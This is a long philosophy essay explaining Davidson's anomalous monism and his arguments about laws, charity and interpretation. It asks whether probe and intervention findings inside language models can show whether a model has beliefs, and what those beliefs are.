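# Anomalous monism and whether findings inside neural networks bear on AI belief

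## Beliefs, neural networks and the two questions at issue

Anomalous monism is a view in the philosophy of mind that combines two seemingly incompatible claims. The first is that every mental event, such as making a decision or noticing a noise, is a physical event. The second is that no exceptionless law connects mental descriptions of events with physical ones. The view is called "monism" because it holds that there is only one kind of event, and "anomalous" because an anomaly in this sense is something that falls under no law. The American philosopher Donald Davidson named the view in *Mental Events* (1970), and philosophers still discuss the argument he gave for it there.

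Davidson was writing about people. Engineers have since built artificial neural networks that answer questions in fluent prose, and researchers can read and alter the numbers inside these systems far more freely than they can study or change a living brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe computer scientists' attempts to establish "how (and if)" language models represent beliefs internally, and propose conditions that an internal representation would have to meet to count as belief-like. But if mental and physical descriptions are as loosely connected as Davidson thought, it is unclear whether a discovery about the numbers could show that a system believes something, or that it believes nothing. Addressing these questions requires a few terms from philosophy and computing.

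### Propositional attitudes

Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) defines the philosophical term "belief" as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Its examples include the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 and the belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. A person can hold the second belief without thinking about Trenton at the time.

Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, a mental state or event whose content a sentence can express. Reports of such attitudes follow a pattern that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) writes as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. Maria may believe that it is raining, while her brother hopes that it is and a neighbour fears that it is. These are three different attitudes with the same content. If Maria also believes that the shops close at six, she has two beliefs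 with different contents.

Davidson identifies the mental by the verbs that express these attitudes, among them believing, intending, desiring, noticing and remembering. In a report that uses one of these verbs, replacing one name with another name for the same thing can make a true report false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of Lois, who thinks that Clark Kent is lovely but might not think the same of Superman. By contrast, if "Lois is smaller than Clark Kent" is true, then "Lois is smaller than Superman" is also true, whatever Lois thinks.

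Pains and tickles have no propositional content, so they fall outside Davidson's argument. A pain cannot contradict another pain or serve as a premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, Davidson leaves sensations aside because his argument depends on the rational relations among attitudes, and sensations have no such relations. Whether a machine could feel something is a different question from whether it could believe something, although some philosophers think that belief requires consciousness.

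### Tokens and types

Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose" has three words if we count types and ten if we count tokens, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* treats both answers as correct. Each token is a particular bit of ink in a particular place on the page. The ten tokens belong to three types: "rose", "is" and "a".

Events also divide into tokens and types. A token is one dated event, such as Maria's noticing at five past eight on Tuesday that it is raining. A type is a kind of event, such as noticing that it is raining, which Maria does often and other people do too.

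The distinction between types and tokens matters because "mental events are physical events" can mean two things. It can mean that each mental type is a physical type, so that the same kind of thing happens in the brain whenever anyone notices rain. Or it can mean only that each token is a physical event, in which case the tokens of one mental type need not have anything physical in common. Davidson's monism makes only the second claim. Similarly, every payment of a debt is a physical event, such as a coin crossing a counter, a pen moving over a cheque or a bank's computer updating a record, but it would be strange to expect a single physical description that fits all payments and nothing else.

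### Strict and hedged laws

A hedged law is a generalization that holds other things being equal, and whose exceptions nobody can fully list in the law's own vocabulary. One example is "Whenever it rains, the grass gets wet." People plan by it, and it supports claims about what would have happened otherwise, such as that the grass would be dry if it had not rained this morning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the exception of a tent pitched in the yard, which keeps the grass under it dry. Meteorology does not cover tents, so this exception cannot be stated in meteorological terms.

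Economics has many laws that hold only if nothing interferes. Earman and Roberts (1999) discuss the law that price rises when demand increases and supply stays constant, and they see little hope of a finite description of everything that would count as interfering. Everyday psychology has similar laws. For example, someone who believes one thing, and believes that it implies another, will believe the second thing too, unless they are tired, distracted, reluctant to think about it, and so on.

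A strict law names every condition that could make a difference, so it has no exceptions. To make the rule about grass strict, someone would have to rule out tents, then awnings, then a wind that blows the rain sideways under the hedge. If they ever finished, they would probably have a statement about the motion of water droplets over a whole region, without the words "rain" and "grass". Davidson thought that many everyday generalizations similarly give us reason to think a precise law is at work, but one that we could state only in another vocabulary. He looked to physics for that vocabulary.

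A strict law can be probabilistic. Suppose each atom of some kind has a one in two chance of decaying within the hour, and no further fact about the atom or its surroundings would change that chance. A law stating the chance would be strict. If one atom decays and its neighbour does not, the law has still left nothing out, because which atoms decay is a matter of chance.

Davidson denies that strict laws connect the mental and the physical, but he accepts hedged ones. He writes that if a mental event of a certain sort has usually come with a physical event of a certain sort, that is often a good reason to expect the same in other cases.

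### Activations, weights and internal findings

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Most current ones are artificial neural networks, which consist of a very large number of simple units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. A weight is a number that determines how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts the weights slightly, again and again, over an enormous quantity of text, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. An activation is a number that measures how active a unit is while the model processes a particular text, and it changes with every new word.

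Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, links a network's weights and activations to two ways of having an attitude. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and the counterpart of such a standing belief would be in the network's weights. A judgment that someone is actively making, such as that France has won more medals than Australia, would have its counterpart in the activations.

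An internal finding is a result about a network's weights, activations or circuits (groups of units that together carry out a processing step), rather than its outputs. Most findings people cite in discussions of belief come from one of two procedures.

The first is reading a property with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To probe for truth, for example, researchers collect a large set of true and false sentences, run each one through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then train the classifier to sort the recordings into "true" and "false". The classifier usually just multiplies each activation by some number, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Finally, they test it on sentences it was not trained on. If it sorts those well, the activations carry information that correlates with the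 sentence's truth, at least for sentences like the ones in the test.

In the second procedure, an intervention, researchers change an activation and observe how the output changes. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The researchers run it on "The capital of France is" and save the activations. Then they run the sentence about Italy again and, partway through, replace some of its activations with the saved ones. If the model now produces "Paris", those activations affect which city it names. If it still produces "Rome", they do not, or at least not by themselves.

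A probe can succeed where an intervention fails, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its behavior. Similarly, a stain on a shirt carries information about what its owner had for lunch but may not affect what the owner does next. An intervention can test whether the information in a network has an effect.

### Why belief might need protection

The wish to protect belief from discoveries about what happens inside thinkers predates language models and comes from a worry about brains. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981) argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is an empirical theory, "folk psychology", and so could be false. He thought it explained almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, learning or how memory works, had barely improved since Sophocles, and showed no sign of fitting in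 with biology and neuroscience. Alchemy was in a similar state when modern chemistry arrived, and chemists dropped the alchemists' spirits rather than refining them. If folk psychology goes the same way, then strictly speaking nobody has ever believed anything. Churchland claimed only that this was a serious possibility, but it is an alarming one, and Davidson's argument seems to protect belief from it. On Davidson's account, we attribute beliefs to make rational sense of someone, and no strict law ties those attributions to kinds of brain event. A neuroscientist who finds nothing in the brain that matches our categories of belief has therefore not refuted anything, because nobody had grounds to expect a match. The same protection would presumably extend to a machine, but it would also seem to make it harder to identify a particular activation as a belief.

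### Possession and content

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of France and it answers "Paris". Does the model believe that Paris is the capital of France? This combines two questions that are easy to confuse.

The possession question is whether the system has any beliefs at all. A correct answer does not settle it, because a quiz card with "Paris" printed on the back also supplies the correct answer, and nobody thinks the card has beliefs. The content question is which beliefs the system has, assuming it has some. The answer "Paris" does not settle that either. The model may believe that Paris is the capital of France, or only that people generally write that it is, or only that "Paris" is the reply this user wants. Each of these beliefs would produce the same answer on a single occasion.

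More behaviour narrows the possibilities. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* uses "belief\*" to mean belief without any commitment to consciousness. His conditions for a model to have the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France include consistently saying so when asked directly, and frequently saying so when the fact is relevant to something else it is producing. A model that named Paris in a quiz and then planned a visit to the French parliament in Lyon would do badly on the second condition.

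People often answer the two questions separately. Someone who meets a stranger speaking an unknown language is sure that the stranger has beliefs but has little idea what most of them are. Conversely, a chess player can doubt that a chess program believes anything and still say that, if it does, it believes its queen is in danger.

For Davidson, though, the two questions are partly connected. He holds that no one can assign beliefs to a person one at a time, because a belief gets its content from its place in a pattern of other attitudes. To have the belief about Paris, a system would also need beliefs about cities, countries and governments, so the possession question has to be answered for a whole body of attitudes together.

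Some researchers prefer to avoid the possession question. Chalmers notes that it is highly controversial whether AI systems have minds, and therefore whether they believe anything. He suggests talking instead of "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly has these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Talking this way makes it easier to get on with the research, but it leaves open whether the model that answers "Paris" has a belief in the ordinary sense.

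### The possible verdicts

Hardly anyone would dispute that internal findings can be relevant to belief in a weak way. A network's insides produce its behaviour, so a researcher who understands them may be able to predict what it would say in untested situations. Schwitzgebel allows for this when he describes views like Davidson's, on which belief depends on behaviour and environment and "not at all (except derivatively)" on what is inside. The disagreement is over whether internal findings are relevant to belief beyond helping to predict behaviour.

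Take the model that answers "Paris", and suppose that a probe classifies its activations for "Paris is the capital of France" as "true", and that changing those activations changes its answers about France. There are four possible verdicts on what these results contribute:

- They are relevant to neither question. They explain how the machine produces its answers, while its actual and potential behaviour, in its surroundings, settles both whether it has beliefs and which ones.
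- They are relevant to the possession question only. They help to show whether the answer comes from a believer or from something more like the quiz card, but what the system believes is a matter of how best to interpret what it says and does.
- They are relevant to the content question only. Behaviour is enough to qualify the system as a believer, and the findings then help to decide between a belief about Paris and a belief about what people write.
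- They are relevant to both questions, so that someone who knew everything about the system's behaviour and nothing about its insides could be wrong about whether it believes anything, and also about what it believes.

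## Davidson's argument that mental events are physical but follow no strict laws

We need to know what Davidson's argument establishes about people to tell which of these verdicts it supports. *Mental Events* starts from three principles that Davidson accepts, although many philosophers have thought they contradict one another.

### Three principles that seem to conflict

The principles that Davidson begins with are these:

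- Causal interaction: at least some mental events have physical causes or physical effects.
- The nomological character of causality ("nomological" means "to do with laws"), or law-governed causation for short: whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
- The anomalism of the mental: there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Davidson's example of causal interaction is the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck*. The people who sank it noticed things, calculated, judged and decided, and these mental events made their bodies move in ways that sank the ship. In perception, physical events cause mental ones. If a lookout sees that a ship is approaching, the ship's approach has caused him to believe that it is approaching.

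Davidson treats causal interaction and law-governed causation as assumptions, and the second is more contentious. He defended it in 1995 by arguing that only the kind of predicate that appears in laws lets us tell a real change in an object from a change in how we describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hedged laws would serve this purpose as well as strict ones. Many philosophers still find the principle plausible, but it remains closer to an assumption than an established result.

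To see the apparent conflict, suppose that rain on the window causes Maria to notice that it is raining. By law-governed causation, a strict law covers the rain and the noticing. If that law linked rain of some kind with noticings of some kind, even with a long list of conditions about the window, Maria's eyesight and what else is on her mind, anyone who knew it could use it to predict a mental event. But according to the anomalism of the mental, no strict law allows such predictions.

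Davidson compares his problem to Immanuel Kant's problem about freedom. Kant thought that philosophy could give up neither human freedom nor the necessity of natural events, so it had to show that the two don't really contradict each other. Davidson argues the same about his own principles. They conflict only if a strict law covering two events has to describe them in the same words we use to say that one caused the other, and he thinks it does not have to.

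### Causes hold between events, laws between descriptions

For Davidson, an event is a particular occurrence at a particular time, which people can describe in many ways. If Walter Scott's death upset his publisher, then so did the death of the author of *Waverley*, because they are the same event. Whether one event causes another does not depend on how we describe them.

Explanation, unlike causation, depends on how events are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bomb explosion that brings down a bridge and is also the most newsworthy event of the day. It is then true that the most newsworthy event of the day caused the bridge to collapse, but someone told only that would not know why the bridge collapsed.

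Like explanations, laws apply to events only under some description. Davidson gives an example in *Representation and Interpretation* (1990), collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). Nobody will find a general law about bridges collapsing near Tacoma, Washington. An engineer who wants to explain the collapse there has to redescribe it, perhaps as the collapse of a structure of a certain strength and design in a wind of a certain speed and direction. Even that is only a start, because it would not explain why a very similar bridge in New York stayed up.

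So if the rain caused Maria's noticing, a strict law must cover the two events under some descriptions, but these need not be "rain" and "noticing." This makes the three principles consistent, and Davidson argues that together they imply that mental events are physical.

### The derivation of monism

Davidson counts an event as mental if a description containing a verb like "believes" or "notices" picks it out, and as physical if a description in purely physical vocabulary does. He points out that this test for the mental lets in far too many events. Suppose two stars collide in a distant part of space just as a man called Jones notices a pencil rolling across his desk. The description "the collision that happened when Jones noticed the pencil" picks out the collision and contains a mental verb, so the collision counts as a mental event. Davidson accepts this result because he wants to show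 that every mental event is physical, and including extra events that are obviously physical does not weaken his argument.

Now let *m* be a mental event that causes a physical event *p*. For example, *m* might be Maria's decision to take her umbrella, and *p* the movement of her hand towards it. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. *m* causes *p*. (An instance of causal interaction.)
2. So *m* and *p* have descriptions under which a strict law covers them. (From law-governed causation.)
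3. This law contains no mental vocabulary. (From the anomalism of the mental.)
4. A strict law without mental vocabulary is a physical law.
5. So *m* has a physical description, namely the one under which the law covers it.
6. An event with a physical description is a physical event. So *m* is a physical event.

The same reasoning works when *p* causes *m*, but it would not work for a mental event with no physical causes or effects. Davidson suspects there are no such events but does not try to prove it.

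Line 3 rests on two claims. The first is that no strict law is purely psychological. Davidson defends this briefly by arguing that the mind is not a closed system. A blow to the head can end any train of thought, and it may not have been predictable from the person's earlier beliefs and desires. The second claim, which takes up much more of the paper, is that no strict law mixes mental and physical vocabulary.

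Line 4 needs a further assumption, since a law without mental vocabulary might belong to biology, say, rather than physics. Davidson chooses physics because only physics promises a closed and comprehensive system, in which physical changes always have physical explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* objects that the argument relies too heavily on this assumption. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind moves the body, which is hard to maintain if every physical event has a physical explanation, whether or not the mental is anomalous. The only dualists left to refute would be those who think that a movement of Maria's hand has two complete sets of causes, one physical and one mental. This is a fair criticism of the derivation as an argument against dualism, but it matters less to a reader who already accepts that physics is closed and wants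 to know where thoughts fit in.

Davidson's argument is unusual because it needs no correlations between mental and physical events, and one of its premises is that there are no strict ones. Before Davidson, supporters and critics of the view that mental events are physical mostly assumed that evidence for it would have to be a correlation, such as a certain brain process always accompanying a certain kind of thought. Because his argument does not need one, someone can know that Maria's decision is a physical event without having any idea which one.

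Davidson distinguishes four positions. Nomological monists hold that mental events are physical and that laws correlate mental descriptions with physical ones. Nomological dualists accept the laws but think mental and physical events are distinct. Anomalous dualists, among whom Davidson puts the followers of Descartes, also think the events are distinct but reject the laws. Davidson's own position, anomalous monism, is that mental events are physical but no such laws exist.

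The strength of the identity claim depends on what sort of physical description a mental event has. In 1970 Davidson held that physical concepts could single out each mental event uniquely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he had retreated from this by 1999, because he had come to think that a strict law would relate the distribution of matter and forces over a whole region at one time to the distribution that follows it, and that the region would extend well beyond the thinker. He then claimed only that some physical description applies to each mental event. This is a weak claim, since "something that happened in the Milky Way" is presumably also a physical description. So even if the derivation is sound, researchers can't conclude from it that a particular thought is neatly located in a particular piece of brain.

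### Why definitions in terms of behaviour fail

Davidson approaches the case against psychophysical laws through an older project, the attempt to define mental terms by describing behaviour. He asks what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars, and tries to answer without using mental concepts. A first attempt might be that the man makes the sound "Yes" when someone makes the sound "Is there life on Mars?" in his presence.

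Saying "Yes" when asked shows the belief only if he understands English, so the definition must include that condition. He must also have made the sound intentionally, and in response to what the question meant rather than because he says "Yes" to everything when he is busy. Each repair adds another mental condition, which needs its own behavioural definition.

Davidson thinks that the failures have a pattern, which supports a stronger conclusion than that nobody has yet found the right definition. Even if someone found a behavioural description that fitted all and only the people who believe there is life on Mars, he thinks nothing could reasonably persuade us that they had. We already know that a belief affects behaviour only in combination with other beliefs, with desires and with what the person is attending to, and that there is no limit to the further attitudes that could make a difference.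 Davidson calls this the holism of the mental. He says that it offers at best a hint about psychophysical laws in general, since these might connect beliefs with events in the brain instead of with behaviour.

### Predicates that suit each other

A generalization can be true without being a law. A law supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, and its instances give us reason to expect more of the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of a room where the only red things are ripe tomatoes and cherries. "Everything red in this room is edible" is true, but it doesn't follow that a green book would be edible if it were red.

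The generalization that all emeralds are grue also fails this test. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone observes them before a certain future time *t*, and blue if nobody does. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. These emeralds give us reason to believe that all emeralds are green, but not that all emeralds are grue, since that would mean that any emeralds still unobserved at *t* are blue.

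Davidson argues that even a peculiar predicate like "grue" can appear in a law if it is paired with the right predicate. He invents the noun "emerire" for something that is an emerald if someone examines it before *t* and a sapphire if nobody does. All emerires are grue, which follows from two accepted laws, that emeralds are green and that sapphires are blue. Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which reprints *Mental Events*, also contains a short paper on these cases. He concludes that a law brings together predicates that we know to be "made for each other" before we look at the evidence for the law.

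Davidson suggests that mental and physical predicates are not made for each other, and that a generalization linking them resembles "All emeralds are grue", but he immediately qualifies the comparison. Green emeralds observed before *t* give us no reason to expect that later ones will be grue, whereas he grants that past correlations between mental and physical events are often a good guide to future ones. The mismatch between mental and physical vocabulary must therefore be milder than the one between "emerald" and "grue". It allows useful rules but somehow prevents anyone from perfecting them.

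### Homonomic and heteronomic generalizations

Davidson describes this milder mismatch by dividing rough rules into two groups, according to how we could improve them. A homonomic generalization is one we could sharpen by adding conditions in the same general vocabulary. For example, the rule that heavy and light objects fall equally fast has many exceptions, such as feathers, but a physicist can account for them using air resistance, shape and density, which are all physical concepts, and can keep refining the rule in this way.

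A generalization is heteronomic if we can perfect it only by changing to another vocabulary. An example is the rule that grass gets wet when it rains. Davidson supposes that most practical knowledge and most science are heteronomic. He thinks a law can be precise and free of exceptions only if its concepts come from a comprehensive closed theory, and that few subjects have one.

In *Psychology as Philosophy*, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson discusses the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides this one. He thinks it is a mistake to compare this with a law about how fast a body falls in a vacuum. We can check beforehand whether there is a vacuum, and we know what allowance to make if there isn't, but we have no similar way to check that no other desire will override the man's desire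 for the omelette. Often we find out what someone wanted most by seeing what he does, and if he leaves the omelette on the plate, we may even wonder whether he wanted it at all.

Homonomic and heteronomic generalizations are both hedged as they stand, so "homonomic" does not mean "strict". They differ in the vocabulary of the strict law they point to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that the distinction begs the question, because Davidson's description of it rules out a strict law that mixes mental and physical terms. If so, calling psychophysical generalizations heteronomic states his conclusion without supporting it, and he needs a separate argument. He looks for one in the principles we rely on when we apply physical and mental concepts.

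### What measuring length requires

His physical example is length. Nobody could measure length unless "longer than" were transitive:

(L) If *x* is longer than *y*, and *y* is longer than *z*, then *x* is longer than *z*.

The same is true of "warmer than" and "later than", so (L) cannot be all there is to the idea of length. There must also be some observable test. Davidson does not say what it is, but suppose that it consists of laying two rods side by side with their left ends level and seeing which one sticks out on the right:

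(M) If *x* sticks out beyond *y*, then *x* is longer than *y*.

Each of these looks like part of the meaning of "longer". But together they rule out a case we could apparently observe, in which rod *a* sticks out beyond rod *b*, *b* beyond rod *c*, and *c* beyond *a*. By (M), *a* is longer than *b* and *b* is longer than *c*, so by (L), *a* is longer than *c*. But by (M), *c* is also longer than *a*, and two rods cannot each be longer than the other.

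Someone who seems to have found three rods like this could give up (L), but then they could no longer rank objects by length, and it would be unclear what they were measuring. They could give up (M), but then it would be unclear what they had meant by calling one thing longer than another. Or they could say that the rods are not rigid and must have stretched or shrunk between comparisons. Davidson thinks nothing forces them to choose one of these answers for good. The principles support one another, and together they partly constitute our idea of a system of rigid physical objects. He suggests that physics can have laws because it has constitutive principles like these, which connect physical concepts with one another.

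### Charity and the constitutive ideal of rationality

Mental concepts have constitutive principles too, but these principles concern rationality. In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson considers a woman who believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she then says something that seems to mean that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, her listener has probably misinterpreted her. Davidson concludes this because he thinks a belief's logical relations to other beliefs largely determine which belief it is. He is not relying on evidence that people seldom contradict themselves. A state that she could combine with any opinion about which island is further east would not be a belief that Honolulu is west of Tahiti.

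The principle of charity requires an interpreter to look for an account of a person's attitudes on which that person is mostly consistent, mostly believes truths and mostly wants what is good, all by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson holds that an interpreter has no alternative to charity. Even to say that the woman is mistaken about Tahiti, we have to credit her with many true beliefs about islands, oceans and compass directions. If she got all of those wrong as well, nothing would make her mistake a mistake about Tahiti.

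The principle of charity leaves room for error and some irrationality, but not for complete confusion. Davidson says that if we fail to find any coherent pattern in what a creature does, we lose the chance of treating it as a person.

An interpreter cannot get around this by asking people what they think. To understand an answer, the interpreter has to know what the speaker's words mean, and working that out requires knowing something about the speaker's attitudes, such as which sentences the speaker holds true. The interpreter therefore has to work out meanings and beliefs together, and at every stage has to interpret the speaker as making sense. Davidson calls this requirement the constitutive ideal of rationality.

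Davidson accepts that physicists also have norms, since they prefer simple theories and throw out careless measurements, but he thinks norms enter the study of thought in an additional way. Observers in every science try to be reasonable. Only those studying thought also have to find reasonableness in what they observe, whereas astronomers, as he remarks, are under no pressure to find black holes rational.

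### Different sources of evidence

Davidson's last step is to infer from these different principles that there are no strict laws. He holds that we can explain physical changes by laws connecting them with other physical changes, whereas when we attribute a belief to someone, we have to take account of that person's other reasons, beliefs and intentions. He concludes that there cannot be tight connections between the mental and physical ways of describing events if each is to stay faithful to its "proper source of evidence".

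Davidson puts this very briefly, so an example may help. Suppose there were a strict law that a person believes that Tahiti is west of Honolulu if and only if brain state B occurs in that person. A scanner then finds B in the woman from the earlier example. But when she wants to get from Honolulu to Tahiti, she books a ship heading south and east. She also corrects a friend who has drawn the islands the wrong way round, and correctly infers which island sees the sun first. By the usual standards of interpretation, she believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu, but the law implies that she believes it is west.

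If we follow the law, we assign her a belief regardless of the pattern that is supposed to make it that belief. Davidson would say that we are no longer talking about belief. If we follow the interpretation instead, the law has an exception, so it was never strict.

A defender of the law could reply that the case will never arise, because B will occur only in people whose other attitudes fit. Davidson admits that a psychophysical generalization might happen to be true without exception, but he denies that we could ever have reason to think it more than roughly true. Later critics have asked whether rationality gives him grounds for this denial.

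Davidson's argument depends on the claim that interpretation never finishes. Something the woman says next year may give us good reason to revise what we thought she believed today, and a translation scheme fixed in advance, by law or by arbitrary choice, would prevent us from revising it. He says the argument does not depend on holism alone, because physical concepts also depend on one another, as the example of length shows. Nor does it depend on the indeterminacy of translation, the thesis of his teacher W. V. Quine that several incompatible ways of translating a person's words could fit all the evidence equally well. If indeterminacy were the only difficulty, we could choose one translation arbitrarily and look for laws that hold relative to it.

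### How much Davidson claims, and how much he grants

Davidson says in *Mental Events* that nothing he can offer for the irreducibility of the mental "deserves to be called a proof". Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, says much the same about three of the companion papers, and adds that physicists also study open, holistic systems. In a later essay, Davidson agrees with the philosopher J. J. C. Smart that philosophy has no knock-down arguments and that at some point we have to judge which view is more plausible.

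In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson also acknowledges that we already know much about how various chemicals affect thought, alertness and attention. He writes that as scientists come to understand the brain's mechanisms better, it would be foolish not to expect more precise explanations of why we think and act as we do. He expects these explanations to be interesting and possibly very important in practice.

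Rough rules like these can also support claims about particular cases. Someone who knows that alcohol slows reactions can have good reason to say that last night's whisky made this driver slow to notice the cyclist. They do not need to know the strict law that covers the two events, or even how to describe the events in the law's vocabulary. Davidson thinks we are usually in this position when we make claims about causes, mental or otherwise.

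### Supervenience, truth and syntax

Davidson says that the mental supervenes on the physical, even though no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. Two events that are alike in every physical respect must be alike in every mental respect, and nothing can change mentally without changing physically. When Maria goes from thinking that the day is dry to noticing the rain, something physical must change too. That physical change can differ from the one that occurs when her brother notices the rain, or when she notices it again on Thursday.

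Davidson argues that this kind of dependence does not bring laws back in, because one kind of feature can depend on another without being reducible to it. He gives morality as an example. If two actions are alike in every descriptive respect, it is hard to see how one could be right and the other wrong, yet he thinks there is good reason to believe that nobody can define "right" in purely descriptive terms.

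He takes a more exact example from the logician Alfred Tarski. It concerns a formal language, L, in which one can do a certain amount of mathematics and also describe L's own sentences by their syntax, that is, by which symbols they contain and in what order. Each true sentence of L has a syntactic description that picks it out, and two sentences with the same syntax cannot differ in truth. Yet Tarski proved that, if L is consistent, it contains no predicate, however complicated, that applies to all and only the true sentences of L. To get one, we have to move to a richer language that adds the predicate "true-in-L".

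In Davidson's comparison, L's syntactic vocabulary corresponds to physical vocabulary and "true-in-L" to a mental term. We can pick out each item using the poorer vocabulary, but we cannot use that vocabulary to define the class the items belong to.

Davidson warns against straining the analogy, since he has no theorem like Tarski's. Also, for all we know, only a finite number of events will ever be noticings of rain. Someone could then, in principle, write a physical description of each one and join the descriptions with "or" to produce a long physical predicate that applied to exactly those events. Davidson does not deny that such a predicate could exist, only that the resulting generalization would be a law.

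### Sheep and goats

An example in *Representation and Interpretation* shows why a list of this kind would not be a law. Davidson imagines trying to fall asleep by counting sheep. Now and then a goat slips into the line. He is so drowsy that he has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat", but he can still number the animals as they pass. Of the twelve he counts, numbers 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12 are sheep, and numbers 3, 9, 10 and 11 are goats.

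In one sense his numbering leaves nothing out, because every animal has its own number. He can even use the numbers to specify the class of goats, since each of the twelve animals in the line is a goat if and only if its number is 3, 9, 10 or 11.

Suppose that a thirteenth animal comes along. The list does not help him decide whether it is a sheep or a goat. He also cannot use his numbers to state the hypothesis that goats have horns. He can say only that numbers 3, 9, 10 and 11 have horns, which may be true but gives him no reason to expect horns on any later animal. He would need a way of grouping the animals that also applies to new ones, and the numbers do not provide one.

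Davidson thinks that each noticing of rain has its own physical description, but that these descriptions may not give us a general way to tell, in new cases, which events are noticings of rain. He can therefore say that someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might still be unable to predict or explain a single mental event, described in mental terms.

The example shows only that this is possible, and Davidson does not claim more for it. Unlike physical descriptions of animals, queue numbers are arbitrary. A zoologist who had forgotten the word "goat" could examine the teeth, horns and hooves of numbers 3, 9, 10 and 11 and soon have a very good idea of whether number 13 was the same kind of animal. Davidson needs the argument about rationality to settle whether physical descriptions of mental events are more like queue numbers or more like anatomy.

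Supervenience seems to imply the strict psychophysical laws that Davidson denies. If events that are exactly alike physically must also be alike mentally, then "Any event physically just like this one is a noticing of rain" looks like a law without exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson suggested in 1993 that the particular correlations that come with supervenience are only hedged. This would make his position consistent, but it is unclear whether hedged correlations are enough for the kind of dependence that materialists want.

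### Sensations and standing states

One limit of Davidson's argument is that it doesn't cover sensations, because they lack the rational relations that attitudes have. His test for mental events is so broad that it counts even a collision of stars, and it may count a headache too, but his argument doesn't rule out a strict law connecting headaches with some condition of the brain.

The other limit is that the monism of *Mental Events* is about dated events, and Davidson says that it does not extend to processes, states or attributes if these are different from events. Maria's noticing the rain is an event. Her belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, which she has had since school and keeps while asleep, is a state, and the derivation does not show that it is physical. In the introduction to his collected essays, however, Davidson says that the denial of strict laws covers both events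 and states when we describe them in psychological terms. By 1990 he was also describing mental states, like mental events, as identical with physical ones.

If the derivation applies to a language model at all, it applies to events that occur while the model processes text, such as a judgment that France has won more medals than Australia. It does not apply directly to whatever the model's weights store between conversations.

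## The view that behaviour, and not the program, shows whether a machine thinks

Davidson wrote about machines in *The Material Mind* (1973) and in two essays of 1990. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not think, because he held that people are physical objects that work according to physical laws, and that someone could in principle build an object exactly like one. But he also argued that a person who knew everything about how such a machine worked might not know what it was thinking, or even whether it was thinking. To find out, they would have to interpret what it does, as we interpret one another. If he is right, internal findings alone cannot settle either the possession question or the content question. He does let some of them count for or against the claim that a machine thinks at all, but people can learn what it thinks only by interpreting its behaviour.

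### An artificial man

In *The Material Mind*, Davidson imagines that scientists understand the human brain perfectly, that it works much like a computer, and that they use this knowledge to build a man, called Art, out of water and other cheap materials. Art is physically just like a human being, and nobody who watched him, talked to him or prodded him would guess that he was artificial. His makers can explain all his movements in physical terms. If someone sticks a pin in him, they can say exactly how it made him jump away and produce the sound "Ouch!"

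Art's makers know the physical cause of each thing he does, and they can also describe what he does in everyday terms, as crying out in pain, for example. Matching the two kinds of description would not be enough to work out his thoughts from his circuits. Davidson points out that to build him, they needed to know only which physical events cause which movements, not which circuits were beliefs or decisions. To discover that Art is angry, or that he believes Beethoven died in Vienna, they would have to watch how he behaves and interpret it, just as they would with anyone else.

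The makers might reply that they know what some of Art's circuits do, because they used a kind that engineers use to process information. Davidson thinks this assumes what they need to show. The figures on a calculator's display are information for the accountant using it, but they may not be information for the calculator. Similarly, something in Art that would be information for his makers is information for him only if he sees things as they do and means by his words what they would mean, and they cannot check that without interpreting him.

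Davidson then supposes that Art's makers discover exactly which patterns of sight, sound and smell dispose Art to say "That's a whale" when someone asks him what he sees. To know what he means by it, they would also need to know what he would say if he learned that the creature was not a mammal, which depends on what he means by "mammal". They would also need to know what he would say if the whale looked tiny but he believed he was looking through the wrong end of a telescope. Davidson concludes that nobody can simply pair a fixed part of Art's brain with the conditions for applying a word. The same problem would arise for an activation that appears whenever a language model processes text about whales. It might mark whales, big sea creatures, or anything that reads like *Moby-Dick*, and we could tell which only from how the model handles many other subjects.

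Davidson rejects the argument that thoughts cannot be described physically because they take too many physical forms. Some philosophers had said that no physical description could cover greeting a woman, since a man can do it by bowing, winking or whistling. Davidson calls this "fatuous", because the instances of any kind differ in endless ways. If the argument worked, it would also show that acquiring a positive charge is not a physical event. So the discovery that two networks store the same fact differently does not support his position.

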